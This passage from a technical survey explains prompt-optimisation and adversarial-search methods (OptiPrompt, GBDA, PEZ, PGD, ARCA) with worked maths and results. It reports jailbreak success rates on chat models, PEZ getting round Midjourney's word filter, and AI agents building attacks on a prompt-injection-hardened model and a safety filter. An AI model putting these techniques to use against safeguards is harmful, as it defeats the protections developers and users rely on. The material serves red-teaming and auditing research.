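### Prompts made of vectors

OptiPrompt drops the requirement that a prompt consist of real tokens. It replaces AutoPrompt's trigger tokens with a few adjustable vectors and trains them by ordinary gradient descent, keeping the model fixed. These vectors, called a soft prompt, never have to be converted to text, so the rounding problem that ruined He and Glass's relaxation doesn't arise. On LAMA, OptiPrompt scored 48.6%, compared with 42.2% for AutoPrompt in the same evaluation. It did best when the vectors started from the embeddings of a handwritten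 prompt.

A larger comparison, *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023), tested 15 models on a filtered version of LAMA. Soft prompts averaged 43.39%, AutoPrompt 32.62% and handwritten prompts 22.00%. Always giving the most common answer in the test set, regardless of the subject, scored 26.91%, less than 6 points below AutoPrompt's average.

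AutoPrompt was especially weak on GPT-2, which predicts text from left to right. On the two largest versions of GPT-2, it scored 12.91% and 15.42%, slightly below the handwritten prompts. Shin and colleagues had described extending their method to such models as trivial, and it does require only a small change to the template.

A soft prompt works only for someone who can feed vectors directly into the model, and it doesn't carry over to other models because their embeddings are arranged differently. AutoPrompt's text can be tried on other models, although it usually loses accuracy. Triggers found on BERT scored 50.09% on BERT itself and an average of 26.87% over all 15 models. Rakotonirina and colleagues raised this average to 29.48% by using BERT to propose candidates and T5, a different kind of model, to choose among them. Other pairings helped less or reduced accuracy.

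### Prompts rewritten by language models

AutoPrompt and soft prompts both need white-box access. Once models could follow detailed instructions, researchers began asking them to write and revise prompts, which produces readable results and needs only black-box access. In *Automatic Prompt Optimization with Prompt Distillation*, for example, Dyagin, Kulin and colleagues (2025) have a model write four versions of a prompt, add lessons from a few training examples to each, shorten them and merge them into one. AutoPrompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, although they describe it as retraining the model.

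Many of these methods borrow the vocabulary of gradients. With "textual gradients", a program runs the current prompt on some questions and gives a language model the resulting answers along with the correct ones. It asks the model how the answers should change, then how the prompt should change to produce better answers, and finally has the model rewrite the prompt. The questions are meant to correspond to the steps of a backward pass.

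In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how closely textual feedback resembles a gradient, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with invented operators. If the feedback worked like a gradient, feedback based on wrong answers should reduce accuracy. They replaced the correct answers with false ones and found no significant loss of accuracy. The prompts also did not overfit, since accuracy on the same 30 questions was about the same after ten passes as after the first.

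Their explanation is that the rewriting mostly adds general advice, such as reasoning step by step or keeping answers short, and rarely uses anything from a particular question. These results come from a single model and varied a lot between runs. Some comparisons rest on only five runs per method, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

One of the best prompts for the logic puzzles included the false statement that a definite answer always exists. The puzzles ask whether each of three characters is telling the truth, and occasionally the right answer is "unknown". The false statement raised accuracy because Claude usually answered "unknown" when it had given up too early. In that run Claude also graded the answers, and the instruction began with its mistaken feedback on a puzzle whose correct answer was "unknown". Melcer and colleagues call this "prevalence hacking". Like AutoPrompt's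 "bishop", it gains accuracy from how often each answer occurs.

More recent methods report larger gains. *GEPA* (2025) has a model reflect on records of its own attempts and combines lessons from the most successful prompts. It reports beating MIPROv2, a leading prompt optimiser, by more than 10%. But a prompt that scores higher can be less usable. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, a textual-gradient method, on questions that require combining several documents. Exact-answer scores rose by 21 to 34 points, but the new prompts made the model write out its reasoning before the required output. With a limit of 200 tokens, 13.9% to 47.0% of responses ended before reaching an answer. A limit of 1,024 tokens removed the problem.

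It is still unclear which revisions help. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, analysed nearly 20,000 before-and-after pairs of prompts from the same three systems. Of the 60 combinations of prompt feature and task type in their main analysis, only two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On tasks that require following a sequence of steps, adding irrelevant material was associated with a loss of about 6 points, and adding instructions for the model to monitor its own reasoning was associated with a gain of about 6. These are correlations, since the systems often change several things at once.

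Unusual strings can also work well without any search. In *Strings from the Library of Babel* (2023), randomly sampled strings beat human-written phrases such as "Answer:" by 12% and came within 1% of the best optimisation methods, much as random triggers had done on film reviews. The newest models may gain less from any method. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) found that structured prompt search did not significantly improve accuracy on frontier reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All six methods it compared tied on 190 difficult problems.

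## GBDA and PEZ: replacing tokens with adjustable numbers

The trigger searches and AutoPrompt always work with real tokens and use the gradient only to choose the next swap. Continuous relaxation replaces the tokens with numbers and adjusts them using the gradient alone. When He and Glass tried this on a dialogue model in 2018, none of their successful inputs still worked after the numbers were rounded to real tokens. GBDA (2021) and PEZ (2023) are two attempts to prevent this.

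### How a mixture can beat every token

Take a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, whose embeddings are single numbers: 0 for A and 1 for B. The string has one position. A mixture with a share $p$ of B has the embedding $p$, and suppose the model's loss there is

$$L(p) = 4p^2 - 5p + 2$$

Token A has a loss of 2 and token B a loss of 1. An even mixture has a loss of 0.5, and the lowest loss, 0.44, comes when the mixture is five eighths B ($p = 0.625$). Gradient descent settles there, but a prompt must consist of whole tokens. Rounding gives B, which raises the loss from 0.44 to 1. Here rounding still finds the better token. In a string of 20 positions, however, it changes all 20 embeddings at once, and the best token at one position depends on the others, so the rounded string may be hardly better than a random one.

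### GBDA: a probability for every token

GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack) alters a text so that a classifier mislabels it. Guo and colleagues search for a probability distribution over altered texts, from which a program can draw as many real texts as it needs.

The distribution comes from a matrix $\Theta$ with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. For a text of 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 5 million adjustable numbers. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities $\pi_i$. At the start, every entry in a row is 0 except the one for the original token, which is 12 or 15. With the same vocabulary, this gives the original token a probability of about 76% or 98%.

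The model can process a mixture of tokens if the program supplies the weighted average of their embeddings:

$$\mathbf{e}(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, \mathbf{e}(j)$$

Optimising these averages directly would lead straight to the mixture in the example above. GBDA instead draws a random sample that lies close to a single token, using the Gumbel-softmax:

$$\tilde{\pi}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\Theta_i + g_i}{T}\right)$$

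Here $\Theta_i$ is the row for position $i$, $g_i$ adds random noise to each token's entry from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, and $T$ is the temperature. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each entry and divides by the total. If two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.5 after the noise, the sample at a temperature of 1 is a mixture of 62% and 38%. At 0.1 it is 99.3% and 0.7%, which is nearly a real token. With Gumbel noise, the probability that a token gets the highest noisy score is exactly its probability in $\pi_i$.

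In the two-token example, suppose $\Theta$ gives B a probability of 0.6. The mixture has a loss of 0.44, but low-temperature samples land near A 40% of the time and near B 60% of the time, so their average loss is about 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1, or 1.4. That average falls as B becomes more likely, so descent moves towards B instead of stopping at the mixture. But the temperature can't be too close to zero, because a sample that is almost exactly one token barely changes with small changes in $\Theta$, and the gradient becomes unreliable.

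GBDA also has to keep the altered text readable. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\ell(\mathbf{e}(\tilde{\pi}), y; h) + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \, \text{NLL}(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \, \rho(\mathbf{x}, \tilde{\pi})$$

The first term is the average attack loss over the samples, which reaches zero when the classifier $h$ scores some wrong label above the correct label $y$ by a chosen margin. The second measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so it favours fluent wording. The third is 1 minus the BERTScore, which pairs each token of the original text $\mathbf{x}$ with the most similar token in the new one, taking context into account. The two $\lambda$s weight the fluency and similarity terms. HotFlip enforced similarity by ruling out certain word swaps, but this loss makes it a penalty with its own gradient, so the search can trade one goal against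 another.

After 100 steps, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts from the distribution and stops at the first one that the classifier gets wrong. It checks the texts individually because a low loss on the samples doesn't guarantee that any particular text will fool the classifier.

### GBDA's results on classifiers

Guo and colleagues attacked three transformers, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, before and after the attack. XLM is a multilingual model, and Yelp and IMDB are collections of reviews.

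| Dataset | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.8 → 6.6 | 94.4 → 5.4 | 95.1 → 2.5 |
| Yelp | 97.8 → 2.9 | 96.3 → 3.4 | 97.3 → 4.7 |
| IMDB | 93.8 → 7.6 | 87.6 → 0.1 | 93.0 → 3.0 |

On natural language inference, accuracy under attack was between 1.3% and 13.5%. Each example took about 20 seconds.

When the altered text was retokenized, about 2% of the tokens changed. For example, "jui" and "cy" became "juic" and "y". The accuracy figures already account for this.

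The penalties clearly improved the wording. In a news story about Turkey's talks with the European Union, GBDA produced odd but real words with the fluency term and run-together fragments without it. It is less certain that the original labels were still correct after the edits. A standard similarity score stayed above 0.8 in most cases, but one successful edit replaced "no" with "varying" in a statement about limits on pesticides. The model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment, and the new answer may well be right.

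The distribution also made transfer attacks easy. Guo and colleagues optimised it on GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 samples per text on BERT, stopping when one succeeded. This cut BERT's accuracy on AG News to 8.8%, with an average of 107 queries per text. BERT-Attack, previously among the strongest black-box methods, cut it to 10.6% with an average of 213. BERT-Attack also needed the classifier's probabilities, while GBDA needed only its labels. The limit of 1,000 samples is generous, but few attacks came close to it.

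All of these searches started from a real text that needed only a few changes. GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them.

### PEZ: take the gradient at a real token

PEZ, whose name comes from the phrase "Hard Prompts made EaZy", never runs the model on a mixture. Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, keep a soft prompt $\mathbf{P}$, but use it only as a running record. Each round has three steps:

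1. Replace every vector in $\mathbf{P}$ with the nearest real token embedding, which gives a prompt $\mathbf{P}'$ made of real tokens.
2. Run the model on $\mathbf{P}'$ and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply that gradient to the soft prompt, not to $\mathbf{P}'$.

In symbols,

$$\mathbf{P}' = \text{Proj}_{\mathbf{E}}(\mathbf{P}), \qquad \mathbf{P} \leftarrow \mathbf{P} - \gamma \, \nabla_{\mathbf{P}'} \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{P}')$$

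where $\text{Proj}_{\mathbf{E}}$ finds the nearest embeddings and $\gamma$ is the step size. After the last round, PEZ replaces the vectors with real tokens once more and returns the result.

The two-token example shows why the record helps. Suppose the search starts at A, where the gradient is −5, with a step size of 0.06. One step leads to 0.30, which is still nearest to A. A method that rounds after every step and discards the remainder goes back to 0 and repeats the same step forever. PEZ keeps the 0.30, computes the gradient at A again, and reaches 0.60. The nearest token is now B, and the true loss drops from 2 to 1.

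PEZ computes every loss on a real string, so it can't wrongly accept the mixture as a solution. But its gradient can still be misleading. At B the gradient is 3, which moves the soft value from 0.60 to 0.42 and the token back to A. The search then keeps alternating between A and B, because the gradient at each token points towards the mixture between them, and the token it returns depends on when it stops.

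Wen and colleagues took the idea from work on neural networks whose weights can have only a few values, such as −1 and 1. Researchers had found that these networks train better when the program keeps a continuous copy of each weight and rounds it only to run the network.

### Prompts for pictures

In its main experiments, PEZ recovered a text prompt from a picture. CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, converts pictures and text into comparable vectors. PEZ searched for eight tokens whose vector pointed in nearly the same direction as the picture's. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses the same text encoder, then generated a picture from those tokens. A larger CLIP model, which the search hadn't used, scored how closely the generated picture resembled the original.

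The table gives average scores for 100 pictures from each of four collections: web images, everyday photographs, celebrity portraits and AI-generated art. CLIP Interrogator captions the picture with a separate model and adds phrases from a bank of over 100,000. The simplified AutoPrompt rounds to real tokens after every gradient step and keeps no record.

| Method | Tokens | Web | Photographs | Portraits | AI art |
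|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 8 | 0.697 | 0.674 | 0.602 | 0.711 |
| Simplified AutoPrompt | 8 | 0.689 | 0.669 | 0.595 | 0.702 |
| CLIP Interrogator | about 77 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.558 | 0.762 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 8 | 0.539 | 0.575 | 0.360 | 0.532 |
| Soft prompt | 8 | 0.408 | 0.420 | 0.451 | 0.554 |

PEZ scores almost as well as the specialised tool with about a tenth of the tokens. Its lead over rounding every time is less than 0.01 throughout, so the continuous record makes little difference to the final score here. The record may help more with reliability, since Wen and colleagues found that methods that round every time need a carefully chosen step size.

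The soft prompt scored well below PEZ on all four collections, even though the image generator shares CLIP's text encoder. Restricting a prompt to real tokens seems to have stopped the search from exploiting quirks of the CLIP score. Similarly, lengthening the prompt kept lowering the loss on CLIP, but the generated pictures were best at about 16 tokens.

Wen and colleagues also used PEZ to get around a word filter. The image service Midjourney had banned a word to stop users from reproducing a famous copyrighted photograph. PEZ found a prompt that reproduced the photograph without using the word, and when the researchers excluded more words, it found other prompts.

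### Prompts for classification

For text, PEZ searched for ten tokens that would make GPT-2 Large classify more accurately when placed in front of each input. It reached 88.1% accuracy on film reviews and 77.1% on AG News, compared with 87.6% and 74.4% for the simplified AutoPrompt. A soft prompt reached 93.4% and 92.8%. On AG News, restricting the prompt to real tokens therefore lowered accuracy by more than 15 points, a much larger effect than the difference of less than 3 points between the two methods of finding those tokens.

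Wen and colleagues did not compare PEZ with the full version of AutoPrompt, which checks many candidates exactly, because it takes so many forward passes. The results therefore show that PEZ is a good way to use gradients alone, but not that it beats a search that tests its candidates.

Unlike a soft prompt, PEZ's film-review prompts also worked on other models. They raised the accuracy of OPT-6.7B, a model several times larger than GPT-2 Large, from 58.7% to 72.4%, while the simplified AutoPrompt's prompts raised it to 65.3%. Adding a small penalty (weight 0.003) for improbable wording slightly improved PEZ's average accuracy on all four other models tested.

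### Relaxation on chat models

GBDA and PEZ did badly as jailbreak attacks, and they still don't work on aligned chat models. Some other relaxations do, although the usual view by early 2024 was that relaxations in general did not.

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* that a low temperature in GBDA makes each sample close to a single token, but nothing makes the underlying distribution settle on one. It can stay at 60% for one token and 40% for another indefinitely, so repeated draws can give different strings.

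PGD adjusts the probabilities directly and corrects them after every gradient step. The first correction ensures that none are negative and that they sum to 1. If a step leaves three tokens at 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1, PGD subtracts 0.1 from each and sets anything negative to zero, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Unlike a softmax, this can reduce a token's probability to exactly zero.

The second correction uses the Gini index, $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, to limit how mixed a position can be. A single token scores 0, an even mixture of two tokens scores 0.5, and the mixture of 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.48. If the limit is 0.2, PGD changes the 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.89 and 0.11. In the two-token example, with B as the more likely token, this raises the mixture's loss from 0.44 to 0.71, closer to B's true loss of 1.

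PGD then takes the most probable token at each position, runs the model on the resulting string, and keeps the best string found so far. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), which reuses the method, also turns the tokens into text and back, so that it checks a string the model would actually receive.

Geisler and colleagues compared PGD with GBDA and with GCG, the 2023 attack that tests swaps at every position. Given 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, an open chat model, PGD succeeded 87% of the time, GCG 83% and GBDA 40%. PGD ran 28.2 steps per second and GCG 0.3, because each GCG step checks hundreds of strings.

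Several details of the comparison favour PGD. It attacked 25 requests in parallel, and the time given is the batch's total divided by the number of requests. The researchers also tuned it on Vicuna using 50 of the 100 prompts they had picked for the benchmark. An attack counted as successful if the reply matched none of a list of refusal phrases, which may explain how GBDA could score 40% while rarely making the target string likely.

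Geisler and colleagues attribute most of PGD's gain over GBDA to the choice of relaxation. The limit on mixing had little effect, since PGD's average loss on Vicuna was 0.078 with the limit and 0.085 without it, a gap smaller than the margin of error. PGD cut the options at each position from about 65,000 to 10, but it could still go many steps without finding a better real string.

### Comparisons with equal computation

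*Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents design attack algorithms, began by testing 33 published methods. Each method had the same amount of computation to find 15 tokens that would make a model output ten random tokens. The tests included *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024), or ADC, which starts with mixtures of many tokens and gradually forces each mixture towards a single token. The table shows the remaining loss (lower is better).

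| Method | Average of five models | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 4.43 | 4.15 | 1.78 |
| PGD | 4.44 | 3.54 | 1.88 |
| ADC | 4.47 | 6.63 | 0.27 |
| GBDA | 11.01 | 12.15 | 7.08 |
| PEZ | 11.21 | 10.86 | 3.66 |

On average, the two newer relaxations perform about as well as GCG, though ADC's results vary greatly from model to model. Tests with random targets measure how well a method searches, not how well it gets past a refusal. *Claudini* also removed features designed for jailbreaks, such as PGD's extra weight on the first word of the reply.

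In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) tested 14 methods on harmful requests to four recent open models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4. GBDA and PEZ did worse than most of the gradient-guided searches over real tokens, though only HotFlip was clearly worse than everything else. GBDA and PEZ ran with their original settings, which nobody had tuned for chat models. The ranking didn't include PGD or ADC.

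Researchers are still developing relaxations. *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent* (2025) optimises the same kind of probabilities as PGD but uses a different update rule. Soft-GCG, from *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026), uses the Gumbel-softmax again and is meant to match GCG in less time.

The best evidence for relaxation comes from the algorithms that *Claudini*'s agents wrote. On the random targets, the agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, got their best results by building on ADC. Their leading version had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best published method after automatic tuning. The same version was then used against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. It made the model output a chosen word in all 50 test cases, while the best tuned published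 method succeeded in 82%. But when the agents worked on a safety filter from OpenAI, their two best algorithms, which succeeded on 75% and 80% of requests, both came from searches over real tokens.

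## ARCA: searching for a prompt and its output together

Most of the searches so far start from a chosen result, such as a wrong label or a particular insult, and look for text that produces it. But someone testing a model before release often doesn't know which output to look for. They may want to know whether the model ever answers a harmless prompt with abuse, but there are countless abusive sentences, and the model might produce only a few of them.

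*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) calls this kind of testing auditing and treats it as a search for two strings at once. The auditor describes a property, and the search looks for a prompt and an output that together have it, with the condition that the model actually produces that output from that prompt. The search algorithm, ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), ranks tokens with a gradient and then checks the best ones exactly, as gibbs-enum and AutoPrompt do, but it computes the ranking differently.

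### Auditing as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be the prompt, $o$ the output, and $f(x)$ the text that the model generates from $x$ by greedy decoding. The auditor supplies a function $\phi(x, o)$, the auditing objective, that scores how well a pair fits the description. The problem is then

$$\underset{(x,o)}{\text{maximise}} \; \phi(x, o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = o$$

To find a prompt that produces a certain name, ARCA uses a $\phi$ that is 1 if the output is that name and 0 otherwise. For French prompts with English outputs, $\phi$ adds a score for how French the prompt is to a score for how English the output is. Testing for a new behaviour only requires a new $\phi$, with no further training.

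Without the constraint, the search could put a polite sentence next to the worst insult in the vocabulary, which would reveal nothing about the model. But the constraint has no useful gradient. As the prompt's embeddings change slightly, the most probable token stays the same until another one suddenly overtakes it. Jones and colleagues therefore replace the constraint with the log-probability of the output:

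$$\underset{(x,o)}{\text{maximise}} \; \phi(x, o) + \lambda \log p(o \mid x)$$

$\lambda$ sets the weight of the output's probability relative to the auditor's score. Greedy decoding is certain to produce any output with a probability above 0.5, because each token's probability must then also be above 0.5, and no alternative token can be more probable. It can also produce outputs with a much lower probability. If each of three tokens is the most probable choice with a probability of 0.2, the model generates all three, although the whole output has a probability of only 0.008.

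ARCA checks the original constraint after every update and returns a pair only if the model generates the output from the prompt. The only error the replacement can cause is therefore a missed pair.

Since each prompt has only one greedy output, the search could change the prompt alone and score the result, but Jones and colleagues argue that this gives too little guidance when the behaviour is rare. If nearly every prompt produces polite text, nearly every swap gets the same poor score. A joint search can first put a toxic word in the output and then adjust the prompt and the other output tokens until the model produces that output.

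A developer who can write $\phi$ could also use it to filter the model's replies after release. Jones and colleagues give several reasons to audit the model first. A filter blocks harmless replies that happen to score high, which can affect some groups of people more than others, and it slows down every reply. A system steering a car may not be able to withhold an instruction. If $\phi$ detects only some instances of a type of failure, a filter lets the rest through, but an audit can still expose that type of failure. However, finding a failure before release helps only if the developer can repair the model.

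### Why the ordinary gradient fails on output tokens

Earlier searches kept the target fixed and used the gradient to rank replacements for input tokens. ARCA also searches over the output, where each token affects the probability in two ways. The model predicts the token from the text before it, then uses it to predict the tokens that follow.

The gradient of $\log p(o \mid x)$ with respect to an output token's embedding captures only the token's effect on later output tokens. The model uses the embedding when it reads the token, but it computes the token's own probability from earlier text. No output tokens follow the last one, so the gradient at that position is exactly zero.

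Suppose the prompt is "Thank you" and the output has two tokens, the second of which is currently "much". These made-up probabilities compare two choices for the first token:

| First token | Probability after "Thank you" | Probability that "much" follows | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| very | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| pretty | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |

The gradient estimates only the effect on "much", so even a perfect estimate would rank "pretty" above "very". But the whole output is nearly 1,800 times as probable with "very".

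ARCA corrects this by splitting up the log-probability. Take an output of $n$ tokens and consider putting the token $v$ at position $i$. By the chain rule of probability,

$$\log p(o_{1:i-1}, v, o_{i+1:n} \mid x) = \log p(o_{1:i-1} \mid x) + \log p(v \mid x, o_{1:i-1}) + \log p(o_{i+1:n} \mid x, o_{1:i-1}, v)$$

The first term on the right depends only on the tokens before position $i$, so it is the same for every $v$ and doesn't affect the ranking. The second is the probability of $v$ given the earlier text. One forward pass gives this exactly for the whole vocabulary, because the model outputs a probability for every next token. Only the third term, the effect of $v$ on later tokens, would take a separate forward pass for each $v$.

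Jones and colleagues therefore write the score of a token as the sum of two parts:

$$s_{\text{Aut}}(v) = \lambda \log p(o_{1:i-1}, v \mid x)$$

$$s_{\text{Lin}}(v) = \phi(x, o_{1:i-1}, v, o_{i+1:n}) + \lambda \log p(o_{i+1:n} \mid x, o_{1:i-1}, v)$$

ARCA computes the first part exactly. This part is called the autoregressive term because the model predicts each token from the ones before it. ARCA uses the gradient to make a linear estimate of the second part, although some choices of $\phi$ can also be computed exactly for every token in advance. Prompt tokens need no autoregressive term because the model doesn't have to generate the prompt.

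### Averaging gradients at random tokens

ARCA also puts randomly chosen tokens at the position being updated, takes the gradient at each, and averages the results. HotFlip and AutoPrompt take the gradient only at the token currently in the string, so their estimate is least reliable for tokens whose embeddings are far from that token's.

For a function $g$, the linear estimate made at a random token $v_j$ is

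$$g(v) \approx g(v_j) + (e_v - e_{v_j})^{\top} \nabla g(v_j) = e_v^{\top} \nabla g(v_j) + \text{constant}$$

As in AutoPrompt, the constant doesn't affect the ranking. With $k$ random tokens, the averaged estimate becomes

$$\tilde{s}_{\text{Lin}}(v) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} e_v^{\top} \nabla s_{\text{Lin}}(v_j)$$

A small example shows how averaging gradients over randomly drawn tokens can help. Suppose five tokens have the single-number embeddings 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the score to maximise is $g(e) = -(e-3)^2$. The true scores are then −9, −4, −1, 0 and −1. Suppose also that the current token is at 4 and the search can compute the true scores of only two candidates. The gradient at 4 is −2, which favours small embeddings, so the candidates are the tokens at 0 and 1. Both are worse than the current token. If ARCA instead draws the tokens at 1 and 2, the gradients are 4 and 2. Their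 average is 3, which favours large embeddings, so the candidates are the tokens at 4 and 3. Comparing their true scores then finds the best token, at 3.

The gradient at 4 pointed in the right direction, but a straight line from there overshoots the best token. The average follows the general trend across the vocabulary, though it could also hide a good token nearby. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging makes the estimate less variable and more accurate over long distances. Drawing new random tokens in each round may also help by giving the search different candidates when the old ones stop working.

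### One round of the search

ARCA runs as follows:

1. Fill the prompt and the output with random tokens.
2. At the first prompt position, make 32 copies of the string with a different random token in each. Compute all 32 gradients together in one batch and average them.
3. Rank the vocabulary with the averaged gradient and keep the best 32 tokens as the candidate set.
4. Run the model on each candidate to get the true objective, and insert the best one.
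5. Stop if the model now generates the output and $\phi$ is high enough. Otherwise move to the next position.
6. After the last prompt position, update the output tokens in the same way, adding the autoregressive term to the ranking. Repeat the whole round up to 50 times.

For a prompt of three tokens and an output of two, a round takes 160 exact checks, compared with about 251,000 if every token in GPT-2's vocabulary were checked at each position. In the published pseudocode, step 4 inserts the best of the 32 candidates even if the old token was better. The objective can therefore get worse during the search, whereas gibbs-enum accepted only improvements.

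### Finding prompts for fixed outputs

Jones and colleagues began with a simpler task, which they call reversing a model, where the output is fixed and ARCA searches only for the prompt. Tianxing He and James Glass had already done this for dialogue models in 2018, using lists of malicious replies. Jones and colleagues ran ARCA on GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion).

The first set of outputs came from 1.8 million reader comments on news articles. Jones and colleagues kept the short comments that at least half of the annotators had judged toxic, which gave 68 outputs of one token, 332 of two and 592 of three. Prompts had two to eight tokens and couldn't contain the output's words or close variants of them, since it is easy to make a model repeat its input.

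Every method failed more often than it succeeded on three-token outputs. Some outputs may have no prompt that makes the model generate them, so Jones and colleagues also report a normalised success rate, which counts only the outputs that at least one run of any method produced. For GPT-2, the normalised rate averaged over prompt lengths was 58% for ARCA, 29% for AutoPrompt and 4% for GBDA.

Normalising raises the figures of all three methods, so ARCA's lead is more informative than the 58% itself. Carlini and colleagues note that ARCA's raw success rate at making GPT-2 produce toxic text was below 40%, even though the attacker controlled every token before the target. A better search might have produced some of the outputs that none of the methods did.

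The second set contained the names of the 100 US senators in office in October 2022. Here Jones and colleagues also tried a version in which prompts could use only lowercase tokens, because many nonsensical prompts were just lists of capitalised words. These are the average success rates:

| Model | Allowed prompts | ARCA | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Any tokens | 72% | 58% |
| GPT-2 | Lowercase only | 55% | 30% |
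| GPT-J | Any tokens | 58% | 50% |
| GPT-J | Lowercase only | 41% | 26% |

GBDA never exceeded 5%. Each run had 200 steps and eight parallel starts, and Jones and colleagues tried six step sizes, so poor tuning probably isn't the main reason.

In both tests, ARCA's entire advantage over AutoPrompt comes from averaging the gradients, because the autoregressive term affects only the choice of output tokens, which were fixed. Both methods checked 32 candidates per step and had the same limit of 50 rounds. ARCA computes 32 gradients per step instead of one, but Jones and colleagues report that it was consistently much faster overall. Its successful runs on three-token comments took 11.5 seconds on average.

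### What the prompts revealed

The prompts with the highest scores were often gibberish. To get more readable ones, Jones and colleagues started some prompts with fixed words such as "She said" and added a term that rewards probable wording:

$$\phi_{\text{perp}}(x) = \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{i=2}^{m} \log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})$$

This is the average log-probability of the prompt's $m$ tokens, excluding the first. The score is close to zero for a fluent prompt and very negative for an improbable one.

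Some of the results are clear mistakes. GPT-2 completed "Oklahoma Senator" with John Cornyn, who represents Texas, and "Florida governor" with Rick Scott, who had left that office. Other examples are harder to interpret. Jones and colleagues list "Russia USPS chairman", which GPT-2 completed with Ed Markey, as a factual error, but the phrase has no correct completion. The search starts from a senator's name and looks for any words that lead to it, so some of the prompts it finds may not reflect anything the model encodes as a fact.

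Similarly, some of the toxic comments are ordinary words when taken out of context, and ARCA found ordinary prompts for them, such as "winners and" for "losers" and "guinea" for "pig". The success rates are therefore a good test of how well each method searches, which is how Jones and colleagues use them, but they don't measure how readily GPT-2 produces abuse.

### Harmless prompts with toxic outputs

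The next experiment used ARCA's full method to search for a harmless prompt that GPT-2 or GPT-J completes with toxic text, without specifying that text in advance.

When Jones and colleagues scored the output with a neural toxicity classifier, which takes the whole text into account, the search returned non-toxic text that the classifier rated as toxic. Such classifiers have adversarial examples of their own, and a search that keeps raising the score is an effective way to find them.

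They instead scored every token separately. They ran a BERT-based toxicity classifier on each token in the vocabulary, stored the resulting probabilities $p_{\text{tox}}$, and added up the logarithms:

$$\phi(x, o) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\bigl(1 - p_{\text{tox}}(x_i)\bigr) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{\text{tox}}(o_i)$$

The first sum is higher when the prompt tokens are harmless, and the second is higher when the output tokens are toxic. Because each token is scored separately, the search can't exploit unusual combinations of words, and ARCA can look up every token's score without a gradient.

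A pair counted as a success if every prompt token had a toxicity probability below 0.01, at least one output token was above 0.5, and the model generated the output when given the prompt. ARCA found such pairs on both models at every combination of prompt and output length tested, while AutoPrompt found none.

AutoPrompt fails here because its ranking lacks the autoregressive term. At the last output position, the gradient of the log-probability is zero, so only toxicity affects the ranking. The candidate set then contains the most toxic tokens in the vocabulary, whether or not they could plausibly come next. ARCA's ranking also includes how probable each token is after the existing text, so tokens that are both toxic and likely rank higher.

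Scoring tokens one at a time can miss offensive or leading phrases made of harmless words. When Jones and colleagues began prompts with a celebrity's name followed by "is a" or "has a", ARCA found many extremely toxic completions. But some of the prompts already hint at the subject of the insult. Nearly the same completion appears after several different names, which suggests that it depends more on the words ARCA added than on anything the model associates with the person. GPT-2 still generated defamatory text from prompts in which every token passed the toxicity limit.

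### Prompts that change language

Jones and colleagues also looked for French or German prompts with English outputs, since a reply in the wrong language is of little use. They scored each token with FastText, which estimates the probability that a text is in each of 176 languages. A pair counted as a success if the prompt's tokens averaged above 0.5 for French or German and the output's tokens averaged above 0.5 for English.

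On GPT-2, ARCA found some pairs at every length tested, while AutoPrompt found none, for the same reason as before. ARCA succeeded less often than it had with toxic outputs. Jones and colleagues suggest this is because changing language is a harder behaviour to produce.

The published pairs suggest a weakness in the objective. Many of the French prompts are made up mostly of words that also exist in English, such as "chef", "tenant", "latitude" and "affluent". One of the German prompts is "sow", which GPT-2 continued with "the seeds". In other pairs the output just completes an English word, as when "trop" becomes "tropical". Jones and colleagues acknowledge that some prompts are ungrammatical, but argue that they still show an attribute changing abruptly during generation. But in pairs like these, the model was probably continuing English text all along, and the change of language appears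 only when the tokens are scored separately.

The language pairs and the toxicity classifier's errors both arise because a search maximises the formula it is given. An auditor therefore has to read the results to see whether they show the intended behaviour.

### Larger models and transfer

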